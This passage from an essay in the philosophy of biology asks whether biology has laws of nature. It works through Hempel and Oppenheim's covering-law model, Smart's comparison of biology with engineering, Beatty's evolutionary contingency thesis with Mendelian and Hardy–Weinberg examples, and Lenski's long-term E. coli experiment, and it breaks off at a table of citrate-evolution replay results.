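# Whether biology has laws: evolutionary contingency, mechanisms, and trained neural networks

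## What a law of nature is, and why explanation was thought to need one

Brandon remarks in *Does biology have laws?* (1997) that whether biology has laws of its own is one of the oldest questions in the philosophy of biology. Physicists explain a planet's path by citing laws of motion and gravitation. Biologists also state general rules, and they call a few of them "laws". Philosophers disagree about whether any of these rules really is a law, and about what biology would lose if none were.

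The best-known candidate comes from Gregor Mendel, the nineteenth-century friar whose experiments with pea plants founded genetics. A gene is a stretch of DNA that parents pass to their offspring and that influences one or more traits. Its alternative versions are called alleles. Most animals and plants carry two copies of each gene, but their gametes (sex cells, such as eggs and sperm) carry only one. According to Mendel's first law, the law of segregation, each of the two copies has an even chance of ending up in any particular gamete. A pea plant with one allele for purple flowers and one for white should therefore pass the purple allele to about half of its gametes.

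The rule resembles a law of physics in that it covers sexual organisms in general, it gives a definite number, and biologists build mathematical models of evolution on it. But it has exceptions, because some alleles get into far more than half of the gametes, which geneticists call meiotic drive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* cites meiotic drive as a reason to doubt that the rule is a law. John Beatty went much further in *The Evolutionary Contingency Thesis* (1995) and argued that evolution leaves biology without any laws.

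### Laws and accidents

Much of this argument starts from a conception of law that came from the logical empiricists, a twentieth-century movement that analysed science with formal logic. On this conception, as Sober (1997) describes it in *Two Outbreaks of Lawlessness in Recent Philosophy of Biology*, a law is a true empirical generalization that refers to no particular place, time or individual. It also has counterfactual force, which means that it also holds for cases that never came about.

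A statement must be true to count as a law, however good the evidence for it. In the 1770s the astronomer Johann Bode published a formula for the distances of the planets from the sun. It fitted the planets then known but did not fit Neptune, which astronomers found in 1846. Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, the paper on which most later work on explanation builds, held that Bode's formula had never been a law, even before 1846, though astronomers had had good evidence that it was. On this view, nobody can ever be certain of having found a law.

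The ban on particular places and objects is harder to state well. Hempel and Oppenheim imagined a basket that holds only red apples at a certain moment. "Every apple in the basket is red" is then true and universal in form, but it would be a poor answer to someone who asked why one of the apples was red. A ban on mentioning particular objects would exclude this sentence, but it would also exclude Galileo's law of free fall, which mentions the Earth, and Kepler's laws, which concern one small set of planets. Hempel and Oppenheim therefore separated fundamental laws, whose scope has no such limit, from derivative laws, which follow from fundamental ones. Galileo's law follows from Newton's laws once the mass and radius of the Earth are filled in, but the sentence about the apples doesn't follow from fundamental laws in any comparable way. Biological generalizations could still be accepted as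 lawlike without much argument in 1948, when Hempel and Oppenheim included "All robins' eggs are greenish-blue" among their examples of sentences with the form of a law, next to one about metals conducting electricity.

They were also lenient about the empirical condition. They counted sentences that are true by logic alone, such as "A rose is a rose", as lawlike, and required only that an explanation as a whole have consequences that observation could test. Beatty requires each law to be true as a matter of empirical fact. This difference matters because much of evolutionary theory consists of mathematics.

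A statement can be true, general and empirical without being a law. Beatty illustrates this with a standard example from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen. Suppose that, in the whole history of the universe, no solid sphere of enriched uranium is ever a hundred metres across, and no solid sphere of gold is either. Both statements are general, since neither names a place or time, and both are empirical, since we could learn them only from experience. But a uranium sphere of that size would far exceed uranium's critical mass, the quantity at which a nuclear chain reaction sustains itself, and would blow apart long before it was finished. Nothing we know about gold rules out the gold sphere. Someone with enough gold could have built one, whereas someone with enough uranium would still have failed. So the uranium statement supports a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened in circumstances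 that never arose, and the gold statement does not. Philosophers call the gold statement an accidental generalization because it is true although nothing in nature makes it so.

Natural necessity is the traditional name for whatever the uranium statement has and the gold statement lacks. According to Mitchell's *Pragmatic Laws* (1997), philosophers wanted natural necessity to explain why laws support counterfactuals, why a few favourable instances can confirm them, and why scientists may project them onto unexamined cases.

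An accidental generalization can still have an explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Laws of Nature* describes the philosopher John Carroll's variant of the gold-sphere example, in which no gold sphere exceeds a thousand miles in diameter because the universe contains too little gold. The explanation goes back to the conditions in which the universe began. The generalization is still not a law, because a universe with the same laws could have started with more gold. This matters for biology, where a rule may have a good historical explanation but still depend on how things happened to start.

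Philosophers still disagree about what natural necessity is. David Lewis held that the laws are the statements in the description of the world that best balances simplicity and information. The limit on the size of uranium spheres plausibly follows from quantum theory and facts about uranium, so it belongs in that description. The limit on gold spheres would lengthen the description and add almost no information. David Armstrong held instead that a law is a relation between properties, so that being uranium necessitates being smaller than a certain size. Both views have well-known difficulties. Beatty concedes, following van Fraassen, that philosophers of science have been better at illustrating the distinction between laws and accidental generalizations than at explaining it. That seems right, and the dispute about biology has relied on the illustrations.

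### The covering-law model

Hempel and Oppenheim cared about laws because their theory of explanation depended on them. On that theory, which philosophers call the covering-law or deductive-nomological model ("nomological" means roughly "lawful"), to explain an event is to deduce a description of it from general laws and a statement of the particular circumstances. Their first example is a thermometer that someone plunges into hot water. The mercury dips for a moment before it climbs. Set out as a deduction, the explanation runs:

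- Laws: glass and mercury expand as they warm, mercury much more than glass; glass conducts heat slowly.
- Circumstances: this thermometer is a glass tube with mercury in it, and it has just entered hot water.
- Conclusion: the mercury column first drops and then rises.

When a mercury thermometer is put in hot water, the mercury drops briefly and then rises. The heat reaches the glass first, so the tube widens and the mercury sinks into the extra space. The heat then reaches the mercury, which expands more than the glass did and climbs past its old level. On the deductive-nomological account, explaining this means deducing it from premises that are true and testable, including at least one law that the deduction can't do without. Laws are explained the same way, as when physicists deduce Galileo's law of free fall from Newton's laws.

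The model is attractive because it gives an account of understanding. We understand an event when we see that, given the laws and the circumstances, it was to be expected. Hempel and Oppenheim concluded that explanation and prediction have the same logical form, so someone who had known the premises beforehand could have predicted the dip in the mercury.

Explanation was thought to need a law because a true generalization can make a deduction valid without making it explanatory. Hempel's later example, which the encyclopedia's entry on explanation repeats, is a school board whose members are all bald. If a certain man sits on the board, it follows that he is bald, but nobody would accept this as the reason why he is bald. By contrast, the general behaviour of gases does seem to explain why a particular sample expanded as it warmed at constant pressure. The two arguments have the same form,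 so the difference must lie in the generalization.

Suppose a gardener crosses a pea plant that carries one purple and one white allele with a white-flowered plant, and about half of the seedlings have white flowers. A geneticist will explain the result by citing the parents' alleles and Mendel's rule. Because the rule states a probability, the explanation falls under the statistical version of the model, which Hempel added later and which also requires laws. If Mendel's rule is accidental in the same way as the generalization about the bald school board, the geneticist has calculated the right proportion without explaining it. The same would be true of every other explanation that rests on a biological generalization.

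Critics of the model pointed out that people often explain things without mentioning laws. Michael Scriven's example was an inkwell that tips over because someone's knee has hit the desk. Hempel answered that a speaker who says "because" tacitly claims that some law connects such knocks with such spills, even if the speaker could not state it. Whether or not this reply saves the model, it does not help biology if it has no laws, since a tacit appeal to a law fails when the law does not exist.

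Someone who accepts that biology has no laws of its own can conclude that it only describes, though this is hard to believe when biologists can explain why half the seedlings are white. They can also reject the covering-law model, as philosophers who favour explanation by mechanisms later did. Or they can keep the model and look for the laws in another science, as J. J. C. Smart did.

### Smart's comparison with engineering

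In *Philosophy and Scientific Realism* (1963), Smart denied that biology or psychology has "laws in the strict sense", as quoted in a July 1964 review in The New York Review of Books. The review interprets him as placing their propositions, in principle, on a level with those of geography and consumers' reports. Smart had already developed the argument in *Can Biology Be an Exact Science?* (1959).

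A law in Smart's strict sense applies everywhere in space and time and can be stated without a proper name, even a hidden one. His example is the proposition that albino mice always breed true, that is, that albino parents have only albino young. He argued that the word "mouse" hides a proper name because mice are the animals that occupy a certain place on Earth's evolutionary tree. A creature in the Andromeda nebula that looked and behaved exactly like a mouse would therefore not be one. Defining a mouse by a list of properties that all mice and only mice have would remove the reference to Earth and make the proposition fully general, but there would no longer be any reason to believe it. The universe is so large that some remote planet may well have albino animals that have every property on the list but do not breed true.

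Smart traced the contrast to differences in what the sciences study. Electrons are simple and are found everywhere. A gas is complicated in detail, but the motions of its molecules average out, so physicists can treat it as uniform. An organism is neither simple nor uniform. McAllister (1997), in *Laws of nature, natural history, and the description of the world*, summarizes the 1963 book as holding that universal laws fit natural kinds, such as the chemical elements, but not historical individuals, such as the planet Mars.

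Smart therefore compared biology with engineering. In a certain make of radio set, turning the left-hand knob might generally produce a squeak and turning another knob a howl. But in some sets a condenser has failed, and in others the factory has crossed the wires, swapping the squeak and the howl. No one would look for universal laws about sets of this make, and the lack of them does not trouble radio engineers, who explain what a set does by combining the laws of electricity with its wiring diagram. Smart held that biologists likewise combine the laws of physics and chemistry with "natural history", in which he included descriptions of cell nuclei as well as of tigers. He meant that explanations in biology and engineering are alike in logical structure, not that biology is an applied science. He thought this likeness showed why the biologist J. H. Woodger's attempt to set out genetics as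 a system of axioms was misguided, since nobody, he observed, wants to axiomatise mechanical engineering.

This allows biological explanations to satisfy the covering-law model, with physics and chemistry supplying the laws and natural history supplying the circumstances. Much later, in *From Physics to Metaphysics and Back Again*, Smart described biological explanation in almost those words, as deduction from natural laws plus the generalizations of natural history.

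Smart's argument about hidden names is weaker than the comparison it introduces. It works for mice, and it would work for robins, whose eggs Hempel and Oppenheim had accepted as the subject of a law. But Mendel's rule is about genes, gametes and sexual organisms, and it is far from obvious that those words refer to Earth. For rules that broad, Smart had to rely on his guess that life elsewhere works differently. The guess is reasonable, but he had no evidence from other planets to support it. A stronger argument would have to show that the exceptions arise from how organisms on Earth come to be as they are.

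### Two processes that shape complex objects

Evolution shapes organisms, much as a factory wires the radio in Smart's comparison. It begins with mutation, a change in an organism's DNA that its offspring may inherit. Biologists call mutation random only in the sense that the chance of a mutation occurring does not depend on whether it would be useful. Fitness is the number of offspring that an organism with given traits can expect to leave in its environment. Natural selection is the process by which heritable traits that raise fitness tend to become more common over generations. Drift is change in the frequency of alleles through luck alone. If a flood drowns most of the beetles on an island and the survivors happen to be mostly green, green alleles become more common even though being green did not help the beetles survive. Drift has its largest effects in small populations.

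An artificial neural network is a program that turns inputs into outputs through many simple connected units. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, the adjustable numbers that set the strengths of the connections, among other things. Large networks have billions of parameters, and engineers do not choose their values by hand. They start the network with random values, run it on examples and compute the loss, a number that measures its error. Gradient descent then changes all the parameters slightly in the direction that most reduces the loss, and repeats this many times. Each step replaces the parameters θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where L is the loss, ∇L(θ) points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and η sets the size of the step. Training differs from evolution in that it involves no population or reproduction, and its changes, unlike mutations, are aimed at improvement. Chance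 enters mainly through the starting values and the order of the examples. A single number, the random seed, fixes both, so an engineer can change only the seed and train a second network on the same task and data from a different starting point.

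## Beatty's argument that evolution leaves biology without laws

Beatty replaced Smart's guess about life elsewhere with an argument from evolution. The argument applies to generalizations about all sexual organisms as much as to those about mice. The biologist Stephen Jay Gould had already compared evolution to a videotape that would end differently at every replay, but he was thinking mainly of details such as platypuses and human beings. Beatty claims that the general rules of life are contingent too.

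### The thesis

Beatty calls this claim the evolutionary contingency thesis. On this thesis, some generalizations about the living world belong to mathematics, physics or chemistry, or follow from generalizations in those fields together with initial conditions. All the others are distinctively biological and describe contingent outcomes of evolution.

The first part is a concession. A falling cat obeys Newton's laws of motion, and evolution will never produce a cat that doesn't. But stones obey the same laws, and nobody counts them as part of biology. The second part carries the argument, which has six steps:

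1. A law of nature is more than true. Nature makes it true, and its truth is a matter of empirical fact, not of logic or mathematics alone.
2. Some generalizations about living things are mathematics, physics or chemistry, or follow from them given the initial conditions. They may be laws, but they are not laws of biology.
3. Every other generalization about living things is only as general as evolution has made it.
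4. Evolution can make a common trait rare again, and it could have produced a different trait from the same beginnings under the same pressures.
5. So nothing in nature guarantees the truth of a distinctively biological generalization, even when it is true.
6. So biology has no laws of its own.

The second step depends on whether mathematics, physics and chemistry can explain a generalization entirely or whether the explanation also needs evolution, as Beatty explains in a note. Chemistry remains relevant to an evolved trait, but it does not account for how common the trait is. Without this distinction, biology would have no generalizations of its own if physics leaves nothing to chance, because the whole history of life would then follow from physics and a sufficiently detailed description of the early Earth.

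### How evolution makes rules and breaks them

Beatty begins with a modest rule, that humans are relatively hairless. Biologists disagree about why. Body hair may have harboured disease-carrying ticks and lice, or trapped heat once our ancestors walked upright and exposed less skin to the sun. It may have become superfluous when humans acquired some 2.5 million sweat glands. Darwin thought the main cause was choice of mates. On all of these accounts, the rule became true because hairier individuals left fewer descendants, so selection removed the exceptions to it. The physicist-turned-biologist Max Delbrück compared natural selection to "the overly faithful assistant of a credulous professor", who throws away all the data that conflict with the professor's theory.

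The same processes can undo the rule, and Beatty distinguishes two ways in which it is contingent. A generalization is weakly contingent when it holds now but may stop holding if the conditions that produced it change. Humans might move to a colder climate where hair is an advantage, or mutations might produce hairier people whom selection no longer removes. Drift can have the same effect in a small population. The rule about hairlessness would then fail, although it had been true for a very long time.

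Strong contingency means that the same starting point and the same selection pressures can lead to different outcomes. Beatty traces it mainly to random mutation and functional equivalence, where different structures do the same job equally well. For example, two populations of a plant might both need a better way of attracting insects. In one, the first useful mutation changes the colour of the petals and spreads. In the other, the first useful mutation strengthens the scent. Once either mutation has solved the problem, the other has much less to contribute, and later mutations build on whatever is already there. The two populations can end up with very different flowers although selection favoured the same thing in both.

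Beatty's main example is Darwin's 1862 study of orchids. Darwin believed that the many species of orchid descended from one original form and faced the same problem of getting insects to carry pollen from one plant to another. He also thought that, at least at first, they had much the same insects available. Yet their solutions differ greatly. Some orchids lure insects or trap them for a while, and others shoot their pollen at an insect that touches a trigger. Different species have modified different parts of the flower for the purpose, and even those that have modified the same part may use it differently. In the 1866 edition of the *Origin of Species* (reproduced by Darwin Online), Darwin asked how we are to understand such "multifarious means for gaining the same end" in orchids so closely related. Beatty reads him as answering that useful variations never arise twice in the same order,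 so cross-fertilization is the only outcome that all the lineages share.

The orchids illustrate strong contingency well but fall short of proving it. Darwin was reconstructing events that nobody saw, and small differences in climate or local insects could have made the lineages diverge. To rule this out, a biologist would have to start several identical populations under identical conditions and watch them evolve.

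Beatty acknowledges that drift can also send identical populations in different directions. He nevertheless emphasizes selection, because biologists often describe it as the deterministic part of evolution. Richard Dawkins, for instance, called it "the very opposite of random". If Beatty is right about functional equivalence, rules produced by selection are contingent too, even though this description might suggest that only rules produced by chance are.

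### The Krebs cycle under two descriptions

Hairlessness is a minor trait of a single species, so Beatty turns to a far more fundamental example, the Krebs cycle. Aerobic organisms, those that use oxygen, get much of their energy from this loop of eight chemical reactions. A two-carbon fragment of food joins a carrier molecule called oxaloacetate to form citrate. The later reactions break the citrate down step by step, release carbon dioxide and energy, and restore the oxaloacetate, which can then pick up another fragment.

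A chemist can describe the Krebs cycle by stating that citrate, at a certain temperature and in the presence of a certain enzyme (a molecule, usually a protein, that speeds up a reaction), turns into the next compound in the series, and so on through all eight reactions. This statement doesn't mention organisms, and it would still be true if every organism that uses the cycle died out. A biologist can state instead that aerobic organisms break down carbohydrates through the Krebs cycle. This is true only if those organisms have the genes to make the right enzymes, and evolution can change how common those genes are. Both statements concern the same reactions, so Beatty's distinction between chemistry and biology applies to statements rather than to things in the world.

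Hans Krebs, who worked out the cycle, spent his later years trying to explain why it is so widespread. He argued that the alternatives yield less energy. A simpler series of reactions could turn the same fragment into carbon dioxide without attaching it to a carrier, but it would produce less ATP, the compound in which cells store energy for immediate use. The circular arrangement also recycles oxaloacetate, so the organism does not have to eat large amounts of it. This is an explanation by natural selection, as Beatty's thesis leads one to expect.

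The biological generalization also has exceptions. Some aerobic species use the glyoxylate shunt, which bypasses the cycle's steps between the compounds isocitrate and succinate. The biochemist P. D. J. Weitzman thought such variation unsurprising, since organisms with different ways of life need different things from the cycle. The shunt is therefore good evidence of weak contingency. It is less clearly evidence of strong contingency, because organisms with different needs are not under the same selection pressures.

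### From Mendel's law to Hardy–Weinberg proportions

Beatty applies his argument to the theory of evolution itself as well as to the Krebs cycle. Biologists use the Hardy–Weinberg law, one of the theory's central principles, to calculate how common each combination of alleles will be in a population on which no evolutionary force is acting. Beatty argues that this law follows from Mendel's law, which describes something that evolved.

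The derivation is short. Take a gene with two alleles, A and a, in a very large population that mates at random. Assume that there is no mutation or migration, and that all organisms survive and reproduce equally well. Let p be the frequency of A among all the copies of the gene, and let q = 1 − p be the frequency of a. If P is the proportion of organisms with two copies of A, and H the proportion of heterozygotes, which carry one copy of each allele, then

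p = P + ½H.

Now consider the gametes. Organisms with two copies of A put A into all of theirs. By Mendel's law, heterozygotes put A into half of theirs. So the frequency of A among the gametes is P + ½H, which is p again. Mating at random amounts to drawing an egg and a sperm independently from this pool, so the offspring appear in the proportions

AA: p², Aa: 2pq, aa: q².

These are the Hardy–Weinberg proportions. The frequency of A among the offspring is p² + ½(2pq) = p(p + q) = p, the same as among the parents, and it stays the same in later generations.

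Mendel's law supplied the ½. Suppose that heterozygotes of both sexes instead put A into a fraction k of their gametes. In a population that starts in Hardy–Weinberg proportions, the frequency of A in the next generation is then

p′ = p² + 2pqk.

With k = ½ this gives p, as before. But take a population in which both alleles have a frequency of 0.50, so that a quarter of the organisms are AA, half are Aa and a quarter are aa, and let heterozygotes pass on A in 90% of their gametes. Then

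p′ = 0.25 + 0.50 × 0.90 = 0.70.

The frequency of A rises from 0.50 to 0.70 in one generation, although A has not helped any organism survive or have more offspring. It reaches about 0.87 in the second generation and 0.96 in the third. Someone relying on the Hardy–Weinberg law would have predicted 0.50 throughout.

The derivation's false premise concerns how organisms make gametes. Its probability theory is sound, since random union still gives 49% AA, 42% Aa and 9% aa once the frequency of A among the gametes is 0.70. Gamete formation depends on genes. Some promote even segregation and others bias it, and evolution can make either kind more common. Biased segregation, called meiotic drive, occurs in many species. Beatty reports that many evolutionary biologists find it easier to imagine circumstances that would favour bias than ones that would favour Mendel's even split.

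Population geneticists can write k in place of ½. The formula then covers both even and biased segregation, but it is a theorem, and Beatty does not count theorems as laws of nature. The value of k in real organisms is an empirical matter, and it evolved. This leaves intact his main point that the rules biologists use to calculate the course of evolution can themselves change as evolution proceeds.

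### Whether exceptions make Mendel's law false or inapplicable

Elliott Sober and the philosopher Marc Ereshefsky objected to an earlier version of this reasoning. As Beatty reports it, they argued that Mendel's law has the form "if A, then B", where A describes a type of organism and B is 50:50 segregation. An organism with biased segregation refutes the law only if it is of type A, because the law does not apply to other types. Waters (1998), in *Causal Regularities in the Biological World of Contingent Distributions*, compares an organism of another type to an eraser, whose failure to conduct electricity is no evidence against the law that copper conducts.

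Beatty accepts the logic of the objection but replies that its success depends on what A is. Geneticists ordinarily state the law for sexual organisms, and a fly with biased segregation is a sexual organism, so it is a counterexample. Even if no such fly had ever lived, the law would be true only by historical accident, because one could evolve. The objection therefore works only for some unusual version of the law, which Sober and Ereshefsky did not specify.

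It is hard to formulate a law of even gene segregation for sexual organisms. The simplest method is to add an escape clause, so that the organisms segregate their genes evenly except when something disturbs the process. But unless someone can list the disturbances, the clause covers anything that leads to uneven segregation, and the law says only that segregation is even except when it is uneven, which is true by logic alone. A useful law would have to identify the organisms it covers by some feature other than the even segregation it is supposed to predict.

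Waters tries to resolve the difficulty by distinguishing two kinds of generalization that biologists often express in one sentence. A distribution is how common something is, such as the large amount of elastin, a stretchy protein, in the walls of major arteries. A causal regularity is what things with a certain internal make-up do, such as the tendency of vessels rich in elastin to expand when the pressure inside them rises. Waters agrees with Beatty that distributions are contingent, but he argues that causal regularities do not depend on evolution. Selection can spread a mechanism that divides alleles evenly, but selection is not the reason that a mechanism built that way divides them evenly.

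This is convincing for arteries, where a biologist can measure the elastin first and then test the stretching. It is less convincing for Mendel's law, because Waters admits that organisms of the Mendelian kind are hard to identify except by their segregation. He thinks scientific practice keeps such claims from becoming empty, because a regularity would soon explain very little if its defenders kept declaring the exceptions irrelevant. He may be right, but a statement can be useful to geneticists without having the empirical content that Beatty requires of a law. And if someone described the mechanism in full molecular detail, Beatty would reply that the result was a law of chemistry.

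### Building the circumstances into the law

A more promising way to fill in A is to name the circumstances that make selection favour the trait. Sober calls such generalizations "source laws" because they identify the sources of selection pressures. For Mendel's law, one hypothesis is that selection favours even segregation when heterozygotes are commonly fitter than organisms with two identical alleles, because even segregation helps keep both alleles in the population. The revised law would be that sexual organisms segregate their alleles evenly wherever heterozygotes commonly have this advantage. The rule about the Krebs cycle already comes close to this form, since "aerobic" refers to the oxygen-rich surroundings in which the cycle is useful.

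Weak contingency does not threaten laws of this form. If circumstances change and the trait disappears, the condition in the law no longer holds, but the law has not failed. Beatty therefore needs strong contingency here, and he argues for it from the rules that ecologists have proposed.

The best-known example is Bergmann's rule, that within a species of warm-blooded vertebrate, races in cooler climates tend to be larger than those in warmer ones. The usual explanation is that a larger body has less surface per gram through which to lose heat. Doubling an animal's length, width and height multiplies its surface by four but its volume by eight, which halves the surface per gram. Allen's rule, that races in cooler climates have shorter ears, tails and bills, has much the same explanation. Both rules relate a trait to the circumstances that favour it, as the proposal requires.

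Both also have many exceptions. Biologists have long explained exceptions to Bergmann's rule by noting that animals in cold places can save heat in other ways, by growing thicker fur or feathers or by burrowing. In these cases the population is under pressure to save heat, so the law's condition holds, but the predicted trait is missing. The defence that worked for weak contingency therefore cannot be used here.

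One could adopt the weaker rule that animals in cold climates have some way of limiting heat loss. This rule is compatible with functional equivalence only because it no longer predicts anything about body size. It is also close to a truism, since warm-blooded animals that could not keep warm would not survive there.

Beatty's case is weaker for the examples he started with. He asks whether we can rule out a functionally equivalent alternative to even segregation or to the Krebs cycle, and leaves the question open. Defenders of source laws would have to answer this, and they have not, but failing to rule out an alternative does not show that one exists. The argument shows that source laws fail for body size and that nobody has established one for segregation, but not that no such law could exist. Sober also replies that if evolution caused Mendel's rule to hold, then some non-contingent generalization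 should connect the earlier conditions with that result.

### Disputes over relative significance

Beatty also supports his thesis indirectly, by pointing to the way biologists argue. In a relative significance dispute, both sides accept that two or more theories are each correct for some cases, but disagree about how many cases each covers. For example, new species can arise with or without a barrier, such as a mountain range, dividing a population, and biologists have argued for decades about how often each happens. They have had similar disputes about ageing, the evolution of sex, and whether most changes in DNA spread through selection or drift.

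Beatty contrasts this with an ideal that he traces to Newton, who advised natural philosophers to assign the same causes to the same effects "as far as possible". Physicists in this tradition look for one theory for each domain, whereas biologists often expect to need several. Beatty calls the biologists' attitude theoretical pluralism and explains it by arguing that evolution has left no laws to find. If different lineages reach the same result in different ways, no single account will cover all of them, and biologists will ask how far each account extends. He takes their behaviour to support the thesis because the thesis explains it.

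Carrier (1995), in *Evolutionary change and lawlikeness*, answered with an example from physics. According to the law of free fall, a body near the Earth's surface falls with constant acceleration if gravity is the only force on it. As Sober quotes him, "every parachutist constitutes an exception". Air resistance also acts on the parachutist, so the law's condition is not met, and no physicist concludes that the law is false or that physics lacks laws. Sober points out that physicists also ask about relative significance when they work out how much air resistance affects a bowling ball or a feather. He sees no conflict with Newton, who advised preferring a single cause only as far as possible, so a good Newtonian accepts several causes when one cannot explain the data.

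The parachutist example does not quite match Beatty's disputes. Gravity and air resistance act on the same fall at the same time, whereas Beatty is concerned with cases where different theories explain different items. He says explicitly that he does not mean the familiar point that a single event has many causes. Deaven, in *Relative Significance Controversies in Evolutionary Biology*, draws the same distinction between asking how often each cause is at work and asking which of several joint causes has the larger effect, and adds that many disputes in biology mix the two questions. The dispute over the origin of species is partly about how often each cause is at work, but in lakes where fish have split into species without any outside barrier, biologists also ask how strong selection must be to keep the groups apart.

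Sober's other example avoids this problem. Biologists dispute how many genetic changes in molecular evolution are due to selection and how many to drift, which is the sort of question Beatty has in mind. The theory depends on the product Ns, where N is the effective size of the population, roughly the number of organisms that contribute to the next generation, and s is the advantage that an allele confers. If Ns is far below 1, drift outweighs selection and the allele behaves as though it were neutral. An allele with s = 0.0001 has an Ns of 0.01 in a population of 100, but an Ns of 100 in a population of a million. Both sides accept this mathematics but disagree about the values of N and s in nature, and a science that has laws can still have that sort of disagreement.

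Deaven reaches a similar conclusion and holds that such disputes would arise even if biology had laws. That seems right, so the behaviour of biologists is poor evidence for Beatty's thesis. Beatty had already seen another difficulty: biologists may accept several theories only because they have not yet found the one that unifies them. He answered that we should not insist on looking for a single theory unless we have reason to think that evolution is tightly constrained. But this answer relies on evolution being contingent, and pluralism was supposed to be evidence for that.

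Two years later Beatty (1997), in *Why Do Biologists Argue Like They Do?*, questioned whether these disputes are worth having. According to Deaven, Beatty worried that the proportions are accidents of history and may change. Deaven replies that they are still useful to know, because a biologist who has learned that selection accounts for most traits has good reason to expect it to account for the next one.

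### Physics and degrees of contingency

Beatty claims only that biology has no laws. He says he does not know whether the generalizations of physics are contingent too, perhaps on how the universe developed, although he notes that the physicist Steven Weinberg expected a final theory that would explain everything else. He allows that there may be no laws in any science.

This concession matters more than he suggests. Galileo's law, which Hempel and Oppenheim accepted as a derivative law, also depends on facts about the Earth that could have been different. If dependence on history disqualifies Mendel's rule, it should disqualify Galileo's law too. Beatty could accept that and reserve the word "law" for the most fundamental physics, but then the lack of laws would no longer distinguish biology from geology, or from much of physics.

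He also concedes that his statement of the thesis may be too simple, because some biological generalizations are more contingent than others. The genetic code, by which cells translate DNA sequences into the amino acids that make up proteins, is the usual example of a rule that began as an accident and became hard to change. Francis Crick called it a "frozen accident", because any change in the code would alter many proteins at once and almost certainly do harm. The philosopher Kenneth Schaffner therefore distinguished such entrenched accidents from ordinary ones. Beatty accepts that there are degrees of contingency but doubts that they fall into two classes, since even the code varies. Mitochondria, the parts of a cell that release most of its energy, use a slightly different version. Mitchell later made such differences of degree central to her own account of laws.

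The biologist Stuart Kauffman raised a more serious possibility, that living systems organize themselves in ways that limit selection to comparatively few outcomes. Biological generalizations might then be contingent, but not to the high degree that Beatty's thesis requires. Beatty admitted he could not judge whether Kauffman was right.

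## How far evolution repeats itself when it is rerun

Beatty's case against source laws rests on strong contingency, the idea that identical populations under identical pressures can evolve differently. Experiments can help show whether they do. Nobody could rerun the evolution of Darwin's orchids, but bacteria go through several generations a day and survive freezing, so microbiologists can rerun bacterial evolution from earlier stages.

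### Gould's tape of life

In *Wonderful Life* (1989), Gould imagined rewinding the history of life to the distant past and letting it run again. He expected a different living world each time, and doubted that anything like human beings would evolve again. His main evidence was the Burgess Shale, a Cambrian fossil deposit about half a billion years old. He thought the animals preserved there had a greater variety of body plans than any since, and that luck had decided which of them survived. On his account, one survivor, *Pikaia*, was the ancestor of all modern vertebrates and could as easily have died out. Wong notes in *Evolutionary Contingency as Non-Trivial Objective Probability* that Gould never explicitly justified the assumption about luck, and that later fossil finds suggest less variety than he supposed.

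Gould sometimes described replaying the tape of life from exactly the same conditions, and sometimes after changing a small detail. In 2006 Beatty matched these versions to two meanings of contingency. In the first, which he called the unpredictability sense and which is also called strong contingency, identical starting conditions can lead to different outcomes because mutation and drift may go differently. In the second, the causal dependence sense, an outcome would have been different without particular earlier events.

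Wong argues that causal dependence is not enough to make an outcome contingent. Suppose every train from London to Paris has to pass through Lille. Arriving in Paris then depends on passing through Lille, but if the signs and trains are reliable, a passenger who sets out for Paris will almost certainly get there. Evolution may include similar cases. Life as we know it depends on the four bases of RNA, but some chemists think formamide, a compound plentiful on the early Earth, tends to produce exactly those four. Wong therefore defines a contingent outcome as one that could have failed to occur, meaning that its objective probability across a specified range of evolutionary scenarios lies between 0 and 1.

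The philosopher Eric Desjardins's account of path dependence also meets this requirement. He defines a path-dependent process as one in which several paths lead away from the starting point, more than one outcome is possible, and the probability of each outcome changes with the path taken. In one of his diagrams, two outcomes both begin with a probability of 0.5, but the first fork makes one more likely than the other. If a trait is path-dependent, a population should become more or less likely to evolve it at particular moments in its history. A biologist could test this by restarting the population from before and after such a moment, and the restarted populations should differ in how often they evolve the trait.

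### Twelve identical populations

In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski founded 12 populations of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* from a single clone. The populations were genetically identical except for a harmless marker in half of them. Every day researchers move 1% of each population to a fresh flask of broth with a little glucose. The cells multiply a hundredfold before the glucose runs out, which takes about 6.6 generations (log₂ 100). Every 500 generations the researchers freeze a sample of living cells. Barrick, Blount and colleagues (2023) report in *Daily Transfers, Archiving Populations, and Measuring Fitness in the Long-Term Evolution Experiment* that the populations had passed 77,000 generations.

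The design removes most of what could make populations diverge in nature. The food and temperature stay the same, no cells arrive from outside, and the bacteria reproduce asexually. Only mutation, selection and drift remain. Drift comes partly from the daily transfer, because a cell with a useful mutation may be among the 99% left behind.

The populations nevertheless changed in much the same way. All became much fitter in the broth, quickly at first and then more slowly, and evolved larger cells that grow faster on glucose. *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population* (Blount, 2011) reports that all 12 also lost the ability to live on the sugar ribose, and that at least three of the same genes mutated in every population. Since most genes had not mutated at all, this overlap is unlikely to be a coincidence.

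The details varied more. When the same gene mutated in several populations, the mutations usually differed. Half of the populations evolved much higher mutation rates. After 2,000 generations, the populations' gains in fitness were similar on glucose but varied about a hundred times more on maltose and lactose. This is functional equivalence on a small scale, since different sets of mutations supported growth on glucose about equally well and their differences mattered mainly when the food changed.

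### The population that learned to eat citrate

The broth also contains citrate, about 12 molecules for every molecule of glucose, to help the bacteria absorb iron. *E. coli* cannot take in citrate when oxygen is present, and biologists use this inability to help identify the species. In January 2003, after more than 33,000 generations, the researcher Tim Cooper noticed that one flask was much cloudier than the others. The team suspected contamination, discarded the population and restarted it from a frozen sample. Within three weeks the flask was cloudy again, because cells in it were feeding on citrate.

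There were two plausible explanations. An extremely rare mutation might have happened to strike this population, in which case it could have struck any of the others at any time. Or citrate use might have needed several mutations, with the early ones making the later ones effective. To decide between them, Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008), in *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation*, revived cells from different points in the population's past and let them evolve again. They restarted it from 16 points in its history and ran thousands of replays. In American Scientist's *Replaying Evolution* (2017), Blount puts the total at more than 40 trillion cells over almost three years, which gives roughly these figures:

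| Cells that started the replays | Cells tested | New citrate users |
|---|---|---|
| The ancestor of 1988 | 8.4 trillion | 0 |
| 60 clones from the first 15,000 generations | 9 trillion | 0 |
| Clones from generation 20,000 or later | More than 22 trillion | 17 |

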